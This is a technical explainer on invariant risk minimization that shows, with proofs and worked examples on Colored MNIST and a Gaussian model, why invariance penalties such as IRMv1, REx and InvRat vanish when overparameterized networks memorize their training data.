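# Why invariance penalties vanish when neural networks memorize their training data

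## Training environments, invariance penalties and networks that can fit any labels

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, so that it relies on patterns that hold in every source. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective, and the penalty is positive when a classifier fitted to one source alone would do better there than the classifier that all sources share. Large neural networks can make this penalty useless because they have enough parameters to fit every training example perfectly. No other classifier can then do better in any source, so the penalty falls to zero, whatever patterns the network uses, and only the ordinary objective remains. Lin, Dong and colleagues proved a general version of this claim in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* and attributed IRM's poor results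 on deep networks mainly to overfitting.

### Invariant and spurious features

The usual illustration comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reported that image-recognition systems classify cows correctly on alpine pastures but miss or misclassify them on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced IRM, turned this into a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. Most cow pictures show green pasture and most camel pictures show desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on sand.

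The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label is the same wherever the picture was taken. The background is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training pictures but its relation to the label changes from place to place. If all the pictures are shuffled together, nothing in them distinguishes the two kinds of feature. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore keep the data in separate environments, which are sources of data with their own distributions. In their example, 80% of the cows in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but the difference in its strength shows that it is spurious.

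A small regression problem from the same paper illustrates this with numbers. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Predicting it from $X_2$ alone gives about 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. With both inputs, the weight on $X_2$ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, and $X_1$ gets the small remainder. So $X_2$ is the better predictor in training, but its coefficient changes between environments. In a new environment where something sets $X_2$ to a million, any rule with weight on $X_2$ gives badly wrong predictions, while the rule based on $X_1$ alone is unaffected.

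### Ordinary training and three invariance penalties

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools the data and minimizes the average loss. Writing $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a model $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its average loss there, and $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ for the set of training environments, ERM solves

$$\min_{f} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f),$$

up to a weighting by the size of each environment. The loss for classification is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. On the regression problem above, ERM puts a large weight on $X_2$, since that lowers the pooled loss.

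IRM splits the model into a feature extractor $\Phi$, which turns the input into a representation, and a classifier $w$, which turns the representation into a prediction. It then imposes a condition on the pair:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{u} R^e(u \circ \Phi) \ \text{ in every training environment } e,$$

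where $u$ ranges over all possible classifiers. The condition requires features for which the same classifier is the best one in each environment separately. Animal shape meets this condition, but background colour does not, because the best weight to give a green background differs between the two countries. For common losses, the condition means that the average label, given the features, is the same in every environment.

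The problem has two levels, since checking the condition means solving a separate minimization for each environment, and that is expensive inside a training loop. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical form, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ includes the classifier and outputs the prediction, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether scaling all of the model's outputs up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$. If it would, the shared classifier is underconfident or overconfident in that environment, and the penalty is positive. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM. The penalty tests only rescaling, but a classifier can fall short of the best one in other ways. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization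 Capture Invariance?* traces failures of IRMv1, some of them on very simple problems, to this difference between IRMv1 and full IRM.

Two other penalties recur in the literature. Risk extrapolation (REx), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), ignores whether the classifier is optimal and compares the risks directly. Its simpler version, V-REx, minimizes

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big),$$

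where $m$ is the number of training environments and $\beta$ plays the part of $\lambda$. The variance measures how unevenly the model performs. With two environments it equals a quarter of the squared difference between the two risks. Training can shrink that difference by making the better environment worse, and the REx paper accepts this as a price that is sometimes necessary. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a defect: where one context has reliable supervision and the other may not, a symmetric penalty of this kind can reward a model for getting worse in the reliable one. REx also cannot tell an environment that the model fits badly from one whose labels are simply noisier.

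InvRat comes from Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, who wanted to find the passage of a text that justifies a prediction, for example the sentence in a beer review that explains the score for smell. They train two predictors on the same selected passage. One sees only the passage, and the other also receives the environment, such as the brand of beer. If the passage is invariant, knowing the brand adds nothing. Carried over to the notation used here, and in its simplest form, the objective is

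$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \big( R^e(w \circ \Phi) - \min_{w_e} R^e(w_e \circ \Phi) \big) \Big].$$

The penalty measures how much each environment's loss would fall if it had its own classifier $w_e$. Of the three penalties, it is the closest to the original IRM condition. Its drawback is adversarial training, in which the environment-specific classifiers are trained to widen this gap in loss while the feature extractor is trained to close it.

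### Colored MNIST

Most experiments on this subject use a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built in three steps from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

1. Each image gets a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random draw flips this label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. A second random draw picks a colour, red or green, that agrees with the final label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

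Digit shape is the invariant feature and colour the spurious one. A classifier that reads shape without error recovers the preliminary label, which matches the final label in 75% of cases. No classifier that uses only shape can do better, because the label flips are random and independent of shape. A classifier that uses only colour is right as often as colour and label agree.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
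|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |

With training environments of equal size, the colour rule averages 85% accuracy across them, ten points more than the shape rule, so ERM favours colour. At test, the colour rule does far worse than guessing. Using shape as well as colour does not raise the best attainable training accuracy, because when the two disagree, colour is more likely to be right in both training environments.

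The penalties separate the colour rule from the shape rule. On the pooled data, the best colour rule gives 85% probability to the label that the colour suggests. This rule is overconfident in the first environment, where colour is right only 80% of the time, and underconfident in the second. The IRMv1 gradients are about +0.087 and −0.087, so the squared gradient is 0.0075 in each environment. The cross-entropy risks are 0.509 and 0.336, and their variance is also 0.0075. Fitting a separate classifier to each environment would lower the risks by 0.009 and 0.011, which is the reduction InvRat measures. For the shape rule, with its 75% confidence, all these penalties are exactly zero.

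These numbers are small, though. The shape rule has an average loss of 0.562, against 0.423 for the colour rule, so in IRMv1 the constant $\lambda$ has to exceed roughly 19 before the shape rule has the lower total. The method can work with a large $\lambda$. Arjovsky and colleagues reached about 67% test accuracy with IRM, against 17% with ERM.

### Fitting random labels

All of these figures describe an ideal case, with averages taken over the whole distribution of possible images. Real training uses a finite number of images, and modern networks are large. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, a 2022 paper, calls networks over-parameterized when they have many more parameters than training examples. Such a network is large enough to fit every training example, whatever its label, which matters for invariance penalties. Fitting every example is called interpolation, or memorization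 when some of the labels are noise.

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels in standard image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary networks without changing any settings. Random labels bear no relation to the images, so there is no pattern to learn. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, a network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% in training and 85.75% at test. On ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, and around 90% even with regularization (measures meant to discourage overfitting). Regularization did prevent one of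 the CIFAR10 networks, AlexNet, from fitting random labels when it was trained with weight decay, a pressure towards small weights.

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only a fraction of the labels, which is closer to Colored MNIST. The networks fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily as more labels were corrupted. The networks evidently learned whatever signal remained in the labels and memorized the rest.

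The experiments have a theoretical counterpart. For any $n$ distinct examples with $d$ input values each, a two-layer network with only $2n + d$ parameters can reproduce any set of labels. One way to build it is to take the function

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\, 0).$$

We can choose the direction $a$ ($d$ numbers) so that the values $a \cdot x_i$ are all different, and sort the examples by that value. We then place the thresholds $b_j$ ($n$ numbers) so that exactly one lies just below each value. The first example activates one unit, the second two, and so on, so the equations for $w$ ($n$ numbers) form a triangular system that has a solution for any labels. Colored MNIST usually contains 50,000 training images, so fitting them this way takes little more than 100,000 parameters.

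The result covers only a finite sample and leaves open what the network does between the examples, so training error indicates little about performance on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents it as a puzzle that training error is low with both the original labels and random ones, while the true risk is low with the original labels and high with the random ones.

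### Empirical and population risk

Two quantities therefore go by the name of risk. The population risk is the expected loss over everything that an environment could produce. The empirical risk is the average over the $n_e$ examples actually collected from it:

$$\hat{R}^e(f) = \frac{1}{n_e} \sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \ell\big(f(x_i^e), y_i^e\big).$$

Arjovsky and colleagues state the IRM problem with the population risk, but training can only compute the empirical risk. Lin and colleagues define the risk directly on the samples, as a sum rather than an average, which doesn't change where it is zero.

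On Colored MNIST, no classifier of any size can have a population error below 20% in the first training environment or 10% in the second, because the labels are generated partly at random. The empirical error can still be zero. About 12,500 of the 50,000 training labels contradict the digit, and a network that fits the training set perfectly has memorized these flipped labels too.

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) hypothesizes that a network trained to zero error quickly learns a simple pattern that covers most examples and memorizes the minority that contradict it. In his retelling of the cow-and-camel story, such a network classifies every beach cow in its training set correctly but would label a new cow on a beach a camel. Under this hypothesis, a network trained on Colored MNIST would learn colour rather than shape, because it would have about 7,500 exceptions to memorize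 instead of 12,500.

The original IRM paper discussed overparameterization in a closing dialogue between two fictional students. The students expected invariance to help because large networks tend towards simple solutions, and spurious patterns are often the simple ones. They also agreed that zero training error is a sensible aim in the realizable case, where some available function makes no errors in any environment. Colored MNIST is not realizable, because a quarter of its labels are flipped. The colour rule's penalties there are small but positive when computed over the full data distribution. Training computes the penalty on the sample, where a network that follows colour and has memorized the 7,500 exceptions makes no errors in either environment.

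## Why a perfect fit to the training data satisfies every invariance penalty

Lin and colleagues give a short proof that memorization reduces IRM to ERM. The proof relies on the loss never being negative, and it applies to the colour-following network with its 7,500 memorized exceptions.

### The proof for IRM

The proof starts from two assumptions. The data are finite, meaning a finite number of environments with a finite number of examples in each. The model also has enough capacity, meaning that at least one combination of classifier and feature extractor has zero empirical risk in all the training environments at once. Lin and colleagues call the set of all such combinations the overfitting region:

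$$\Omega = \big\{ (w, \Phi) : \hat{R}^e(w \circ \Phi) = 0 \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr} \big\}.$$

Their Proposition 1 states that every member of $\Omega$ solves the IRM problem and that IRM reduces to ERM on $\Omega$. The proposition follows in three steps.

1. Take any pair $(\bar{w}, \bar{\Phi})$ in $\Omega$ and hold its features $\bar{\Phi}$ fixed. No other classifier can have a risk below zero, so none can beat $\bar{w}$ in any environment. That is exactly the IRM condition.
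2. The IRM objective is the sum of the risks over the environments. For this pair the sum is zero, which is the lowest possible value. The pair therefore meets the condition and minimizes the objective.
3. A pair outside $\Omega$ has a positive risk in at least one environment, so its sum is positive. It cannot be a solution, even if it meets the condition.

The solutions of IRM are therefore exactly the members of $\Omega$. ERM minimizes the same sum without the condition and has the same solutions, so the condition excludes none of them.

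The invariance condition requires the average label given the features to be the same in every environment, and a network that fits every training example meets it. If the feature is the network's output, then all the training examples with output 1 have label 1 in every environment. The relation between output and label is perfectly stable across the sample because the network has adjusted its output example by example. The condition does not distinguish this from stability that comes from a real regularity.

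The proof uses only the capacity assumption. When labels are noisy, that assumption is believable because the data are finite. With unlimited data, the same image would eventually appear with both labels, and no function fits both. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) remark in *Malign Overfitting* that any classifier can be made to interpolate a finite sample by adding "special cases" for the training points. So the colour rule, the shape rule and a rule that reads one corner pixel each have a counterpart in $\Omega$ that agrees with it on every new image. Some members of $\Omega$ do well in a new environment and others do arbitrarily badly.

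### The same argument for IRMv1, REx and InvRat

Lin and colleagues also showed that all three penalties are zero on $\Omega$. For IRMv1, they also assume that the risk is differentiable with respect to the classifier. Suppose that at some point of $\Omega$ the gradient of one environment's risk were a nonzero vector $v$. A small step of size $t$ against the gradient would lower that risk by about $t\|v\|^2$. The risk is already zero, so it would become negative, which is impossible. The gradient is therefore zero in every environment, and so is the whole IRMv1 objective. Neither of its terms can be negative, so zero is its minimum (Corollary 1).

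The gradient in the corollary is taken with respect to all the classifier's weights. Changing the dummy multiplier in the original IRMv1 only rescales these weights, which moves them in a single direction, so the derivative with respect to the multiplier vanishes too.

The risks are all zero, so their variance, which REx penalizes, is also zero. For InvRat, no environment's own classifier can have a lower risk than the shared one, whose risk is already zero, so the gap between them is zero.

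It is no accident that IRMv1 and InvRat fail together. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, derive one from the other. Let the environment-specific classifier start at the shared one and take a single gradient step of size $\eta$. Its risk then falls by

$$\hat{R}^e(w) - \hat{R}^e\big(w - \eta \nabla \hat{R}^e(w)\big) = \eta\, \big\|\nabla \hat{R}^e(w)\big\|^2 + O(\eta^2),$$

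which is the IRMv1 penalty up to a constant. IRMv1 measures the start of the improvement that InvRat measures in full. When the shared classifier already has zero risk, there is nothing to improve.

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether there are non-invariant predictors that neither the ordinary loss nor the penalty would discard. They considered cases such as features that are always zero. Every linear classifier is equally good on such features, so the penalty vanishes, but the predictions are poor and the ordinary loss rules them out. Neither the loss nor the penalty rules out an interpolating network, even if it is not invariant.

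In "Invariant Risk Minimization", Arjovsky et al. hoped that each new environment would remove one degree of freedom from the set of solutions, so that enough varied environments would leave only the invariant one. For a linear predictor with weights $v$, they showed that invariance amounts to one equation per environment, $v^{\top} \nabla R^e(v) = 0$, where $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$. A perfect fit to the training data makes the gradient of every training risk, $\nabla \hat{R}^e(v)$, zero, which solves all of these equations however many there are. More environments can help only if they add so many examples that the network can no longer fit them all.

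*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion for IRMv1 without assuming a perfect fit. It constructs a nonlinear predictor that equals the best invariant predictor on nearly all of the training data and the ERM solution everywhere else. The penalty is tiny because so few training inputs fall where the predictor equals the ERM solution. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, most inputs fall there. Lin and colleagues object that this result covers only IRMv1 and depends on predictors that jump at the edge of the region where the data lie. They add that it is hard to verify whether trained networks resemble such predictors. Their own assumptions are easier to check, but their result applies only when the fit is perfect.

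### A worked example with four data points

A small table is enough to check the argument by hand. It has two environments with two examples each. The feature $s$ is spurious because it equals the label in environment 1 but is always 1 in environment 2. The feature $r$ is noise that happens to be 1 for a single example.

| Environment | Label $y$ | Spurious feature $s$ | Noise feature $r$ | $s - 2r$ |
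|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Under the squared loss, averaged within each environment, the predictor $f = s$ makes no error in environment 1. In environment 2 it predicts 1 for both examples and is wrong by 2 on the last, so its risk is $(0 + 4)/2 = 2$. The derivative of this risk with respect to the dummy multiplier is 2 (twice the mean of $f(f - y)$), and its square is 4. The variance of the two risks, 0 and 2, is 1. InvRat compares the risk in environment 2 with that of the best predictor there that uses only $s$. Since $s$ is constant in that environment, the best predictor outputs the average label, 0, and has a risk of 1, so the gap is $2 - 1 = 1$. All three penalties are positive, as they should be for a spurious predictor.

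The predictor $f = s - 2r$ reproduces all four labels, so its risks, their gradients, their variance and the InvRat gaps are all zero. Yet it still puts a weight of 1 on $s$, and memorizes the one example that contradicts $s$ by using the noise feature $r$ to reverse the prediction there. It misclassifies every new case where $s$ has the opposite sign to the label and $r$ is 0.

The IRMv1 and REx totals for $s - 2r$ are zero at any penalty weight. For $s$, the total is $2 + 4\lambda$ under IRMv1 and $2 + \beta$ under REx. A larger weight raises the total for $s$, but $s$ already had a higher loss than $s - 2r$ under ERM.

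On Colored MNIST, a large weight $\lambda$ can even work against the invariant rule. Without memorization, a $\lambda$ above roughly 19 was enough to give the shape rule a lower total loss than the colour rule. No $\lambda$ is enough against a colour network that has memorized its exceptions, because that network's penalty is zero. The shape rule's own penalty is exactly zero only on the full distribution. In a sample of 25,000 images per environment, the share of flipped labels differs a little from 25% by chance, and the squared gradient averages about 0.000009. With $\lambda = 10^4$, a typical value, this adds 0.09 to the shape rule's loss of 0.562, and with $\lambda = 10^6$ it adds 9.

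### When the loss approaches zero but does not reach it

A network can reach a risk of exactly zero with the squared loss but not with cross-entropy, because a finite output never gives a probability of exactly 1. As Lopez-Paz points out, cross-entropy with deterministic labels is minimized only as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, so training keeps increasing the magnitude of the outputs even after every example is classified correctly. No classification network with finite weights therefore strictly satisfies the capacity assumption under cross-entropy. The result for cross-entropy holds in the limit as the risks approach zero, so it matters how fast the penalties shrink as the risks do.

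Lin and colleagues cover this case for REx in their supplement. If every environment's risk is at most $\varepsilon$, the variance of the risks is at most $\varepsilon^2$. This bound can be tightened to $\varepsilon^2/4$, the largest possible variance of numbers between 0 and $\varepsilon$. For InvRat, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ because it can never exceed the shared classifier's risk.

IRMv1 takes a little more work. With the squared loss, write $\langle \cdot \rangle$ for the average over the examples of one environment. The derivative with respect to the dummy multiplier is

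$$g = \frac{d}{dw} \big\langle (w f - y)^2 \big\rangle \Big|_{w=1} = 2 \big\langle f (f - y) \big\rangle .$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the averages of the squares, which gives

$$g^2 \le 4\, \langle f^2 \rangle \, \big\langle (f - y)^2 \big\rangle = 4\, \langle f^2 \rangle\, \hat{R}^e(f).$$

The penalty is therefore at most $4 \langle f^2 \rangle$ times the risk. For labels of 1 and −1, a nearly perfect fit has $\langle f^2 \rangle$ close to 1, so the penalty is at most about four times the risk and goes to zero as the risk does. The penalty equals the bound when all the outputs are too large by the same factor. For the predictor $s$ in the worked example, the bound in environment 2 is 8 and the actual penalty is 4.

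The usual loss for two-class classification is the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy written for labels of 1 and −1. It depends on the unnormalized margin $m = y f$, the label times the raw output, which is positive when the prediction is correct. If every example in an environment has the same margin, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ and the squared gradient is $\big(m / (1 + e^{m})\big)^2$.

| Margin of every example | Probability given to the correct label | Loss | Squared gradient | Squared gradient × $10^4$ |
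|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.072 | 723 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |

Training accuracy is 100% in every row, but the penalty falls by a factor of about 350,000 from the top row to the bottom. This can happen without any change to the features. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs increases every margin, and the loss and the penalty both tend to zero as the scale grows.

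The last column shows that a large $\lambda$ has some effect before the limit. Lin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^4$ in all their experiments and found that performance was not sensitive to it above $10^3$. At $10^4$, a colour network that has memorized its exceptions has a lower total than the shape rule only when its margins exceed about 6.8. At $10^6$, the threshold is about 9.4. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of $\lambda$, so a stronger penalty requires only a somewhat more confident fit, which the network can reach by scaling up its outputs.

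The same network could have a much larger penalty on new images from its training environments. Suppose it predicts from colour on these images, with outputs of 10 or −10. Colour is wrong for 20% of new images in the first environment and 10% in the second, and each error contributes about 10 to the gradient before averaging. The squared gradients would be about 4 and 1, compared with 0.0000002 on the training images.

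### More features than examples

Zhou and colleagues give a version of the result based on a counting argument. Their linear model has three kinds of input. The label is a fixed combination of $d_{inv}$ invariant features plus noise. The $d_s$ spurious features are copies of the label with noise that differs between environments. The remaining $d_r$ features are random and unrelated to the label. They regard having many random features as a direct consequence of overparameterization.

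Suppose a mask $\Phi$ of zeros and ones selects features, and a linear classifier is fitted to the selected features with the squared loss. Let $\hat{L}(\Phi)$ be the lowest value of the IRM objective with that mask. IRM identifies the invariant features only if the mask that selects exactly those features, $\Phi_{inv}$, has a strictly lower $\hat{L}$ than every other mask.

Their Proposition 1 states that this fails as soon as there are more features than examples. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples in the two environments,

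$$d_{inv} + d_s + d_r > n_1 + n_2 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \hat{L}(\Phi_{all}) = 0 \le \hat{L}(\Phi_{inv}),$$

where $\Phi_{all}$ selects everything. Fitting all the labels means solving $n_1 + n_2$ linear equations, one per example, and each feature's weight is an unknown. With more unknowns than equations, a solution exists unless the inputs happen to be linearly dependent. That solution has zero risk in both environments, so its penalty is zero too. The invariant mask usually does worse, because a few invariant features cannot reproduce the noise in the labels.

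By Corollary 1, if $d_s + d_r > n_1 + n_2$, the spurious and random features alone can reach zero training loss, so a predictor that ignores every invariant feature is among the optimal solutions.

The two thresholds are close. For instance, with 1,000 examples per environment and 10 invariant features, the full set of features can fit all the training data once there are 1,991 spurious and random features. Once there are 2,001, the spurious and random features can fit the data on their own. Zhou and colleagues expect invariant features to be few in practice and the others to be numerous, so a model large enough to fit all the training data is typically also large enough to fit it without the invariant features.

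Both results hold however the environments differ. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no choice of environments can make IRM work once the model is overparameterized. The number of features can also be smaller than the number of examples. In the worked example, two features were enough for four data points, because three of the points gave the same equation.

### Optimal solutions and the solutions that training finds

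All these results describe which solutions are optimal, but they don't determine which of them, if any, a training run reaches. A network that uses digit shape and has memorized its 12,500 flipped labels is also in $\Omega$ and would do well at test time, but the objective gives it the same value as the colour network.

If gradient descent on a linear model starts from zero weights and reaches a perfect fit, IRMv1 and REx give the same predictor as ERM, whatever the value of $\lambda$. All three objectives depend on the weights only through the outputs on the training examples, so every gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore remain such a combination. Only one interpolating predictor has this form, because the difference between two of them would be a combination of training inputs that is orthogonal to every training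 input, and hence zero. It is also the interpolating predictor with the smallest weight norm.

The quality of that predictor depends on details that the penalty does not measure, such as the units of the features. If the worked example also has an invariant feature $c$ that equals the label for all four data points, the perfect fit with the smallest weights puts $5/6$ on $c$, $1/6$ on $s$ and $-1/3$ on $r$. On a new case with $s$ reversed and $r = 0$, its output is two thirds of the correct label, so the predicted class is correct. If the same data are recorded in other units, with $s$ as 2 or −2 and $r$ as 10 where it was 1, the smallest weights become about 0.22 on $c$, 0.39 on $s$ and −0.16 on $r$. The output on the same new case then has the wrong sign and a magnitude of 0.55. The penalties are zero in both versions.

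The students in the IRM paper's closing dialogue discuss a more extreme example of the same kind, in which the invariant input needs weights on the order of $10^6$ and the spurious one needs only tiny weights. They expect invariance methods to help. But with only $n$ examples for $2n$ inputs, a model can fit the training data perfectly, and then the penalty is zero and cannot correct the model.

For nonlinear networks, the path that training takes matters more, because the features change during training and the penalty is not zero along the way. The penalty can even prevent the network from reaching a perfect fit. When all margins are equal, the squared gradient in the logistic case rises from zero at a margin of 0 to about 0.078 at a margin of 1.3, and then falls. With $\lambda = 10^4$, that peak adds about 775 to the objective, while the loss of a network whose outputs are all zero is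 only 0.69. A strong penalty from the first step could therefore hold the outputs near zero. In their Colored MNIST runs, Lin and colleagues switched the penalty on at step 200 of 1,500, when the network had already learned something.

The original success on Colored MNIST is consistent with this. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with IRM had a training accuracy of 70.8%, below even the 75% of the shape rule, so it had not memorized its data and was far from $\Omega$. A network of that size may well have been able to reach a lower value of the objective, but training did not find one. A low penalty is also a weak guide to test performance. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) compared variants of Bayesian IRM, a later method, on Colored MNIST over the last 50 epochs of training. The variants reduced the IRMv1 penalty in the training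 environments about equally well, but their test performance differed notably.

A non-invariant solution can be optimal without training ever reaching it, but in at least one setting training can be shown to reach one. For a linear model with Gaussian data, Wald and colleagues proved that every learning rule that separates its training data with a positive margin can fail to be invariant, even though invariant rules that separate the data exist.

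## Why no rule that separates the training data can be relied on to be invariant

The zero-penalty argument leaves open whether another penalty, or another way of choosing among perfect fits, could pick an invariant one. Wald and colleagues proved that no such method exists in a simple family of problems. Their result covers every procedure that takes the training data and returns a linear classifier that separates them, meaning that every training example lies on the correct side of the boundary and at some distance from it.

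### A Gaussian model with one core and one spurious direction

An input $x$ in this model is a list of $d$ numbers, and the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the input is Gaussian:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}\big(y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The core direction $\mu_c$ is the invariant feature, and the perpendicular direction $\mu_s$ is the spurious one. Their lengths are $r_c$ and $r_s$. Environments differ only in $\theta$, a number between −1 and 1 that sets the strength and sign of the spurious direction's correlation with the label. The learner receives $N_1$ examples from an environment with $\theta_1$ and $N_2$ from one with $\theta_2$, so $N = N_1 + N_2$.

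A linear classifier with weights $w$ predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. In the environment $\theta$, the product $y\,(w \cdot x)$ has mean $w \cdot \mu_c + \theta\, w \cdot \mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, and the classifier errs when the product is negative. The robust error is the error rate at the worst $\theta$, which is always 1 or −1. If $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$, then

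$$\text{robust error}(w) = Q\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu_c - |w \cdot \mu_s|}{\sigma \|w\|}\right).$$

It reaches 1/2, or chance level, when the classifier's overlap with the spurious direction equals its overlap with the core direction.

The normalized margin of $w$ is

$$\min_i \frac{y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)}{\|w\|\,\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}}.$$

Dividing by $\|w\|$ makes the margin independent of the scale of the weights. The other factor is roughly the length of an input, so margins are comparable between inputs of different dimension.

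### The three claims

The theorem assumes sample sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$ above 65, a margin $\gamma$ of at most $1/(4\sqrt{N})$ and any target error $\varepsilon > 0$. It sets $\theta_1 = 1$ and requires $\theta_2 > -N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288 N_2}$, which rules out a second environment where the spurious correlation is strongly reversed. For any such choice, there are values of $r_c$, $r_s$, $\sigma$ and $d > N$ for which three claims each hold with probability at least 99%.

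1. *Invariance is attainable.* A two-phase algorithm that does not separate the data finds a classifier with a robust error below $\varepsilon$.
2. *Interpolation is attainable.* The average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data with a normalized margin above $1/(4\sqrt{N})$.
3. *Interpolation precludes invariance.* Let $\mu_c$ point in a random direction and $\mu_s$ in a random direction perpendicular to it. Any classifier learned from the two datasets that separates them with normalized margin $\gamma$ then has a robust error of at least 1/2.

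Without the first claim, the third could be true for an uninteresting reason, such as the core signal being too weak for any learner to find. The data here contain enough information to learn an almost perfectly robust classifier, but a learner that always separates the training data cannot use that information.

### How a margin forces weight onto the spurious direction

Most of the proof rests on a property of high-dimensional noise. When $d$ is much larger than $N$, the noise in different examples is nearly perpendicular, and every example has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Any weight vector splits into a combination of the training inputs and a remainder that is perpendicular to all of them:

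$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i\, y_i x_i + v.$$

The remainder $v$ has no effect on the training margins. It also can't be chosen to reliably cancel the classifier's overlap with the spurious direction $\mu_s$ in a new environment, because the data contain no information about where $\mu_s$ points outside their span. Since the direction of $\mu_s$ is random, $v$ is as likely to increase the overlap as to reduce it, and the typical size of its contribution, about $r_s\|v\|/\sqrt{d}$, is negligible in high dimension. Any reliable reduction in the overlap must therefore come from the classifier's component in the span of the data.

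Within the span, a margin controls the coefficients one by one. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, example $i$ has a margin of about $\beta_i \sigma^2 d$, and the weight vector has a length of at least about $\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\|\beta\|$. A normalized margin of $\gamma$ therefore requires

$$\beta_i \ \ge\ \gamma\,\|\beta\| \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Every example has to enter the classifier with a positive coefficient, and each brings its share of the signal with it. An example from environment $e$ contains $\mu_c + \theta_e\mu_s$ once it is multiplied by its label. Writing $B_1$ and $B_2$ for the sums of the coefficients in the two environments, the overlaps are approximately

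$$w \cdot \mu_c \approx r_c^2\,(B_1 + B_2), \qquad w \cdot \mu_s \approx r_s^2\,(\theta_1 B_1 + \theta_2 B_2).$$

Take $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, so that the spurious direction is informative only in the first environment. The margin makes $B_1$ at least $N_1\gamma\|\beta\|$, while $B_1 + B_2$ can be at most $\sqrt{N}\,\|\beta\|$. The spurious overlap is therefore the larger one whenever

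$$\frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2} \ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt{N}}{N_1 \gamma},$$

and the robust error is then at least 1/2. The theorem is free to choose $r_s$ after $\gamma$, so it can always meet this condition.

The same sums explain the restriction on $\theta_2$. If $\theta_2$ is negative, the second environment's examples reduce the spurious overlap. They can reduce it by at most $|\theta_2|\sqrt{N_2}\,\|\beta\|$, which is too little to cancel $N_1\gamma\|\beta\|$ as long as $|\theta_2|$ is below $N_1\gamma/\sqrt{N_2}$. The theorem's bound is stricter than this by a factor of about 17. Without the restriction, the claim would be false. For example, with $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = -1$ and equal sample sizes, the spurious parts cancel in the plain average of all the examples, which is therefore invariant and also separates the data.

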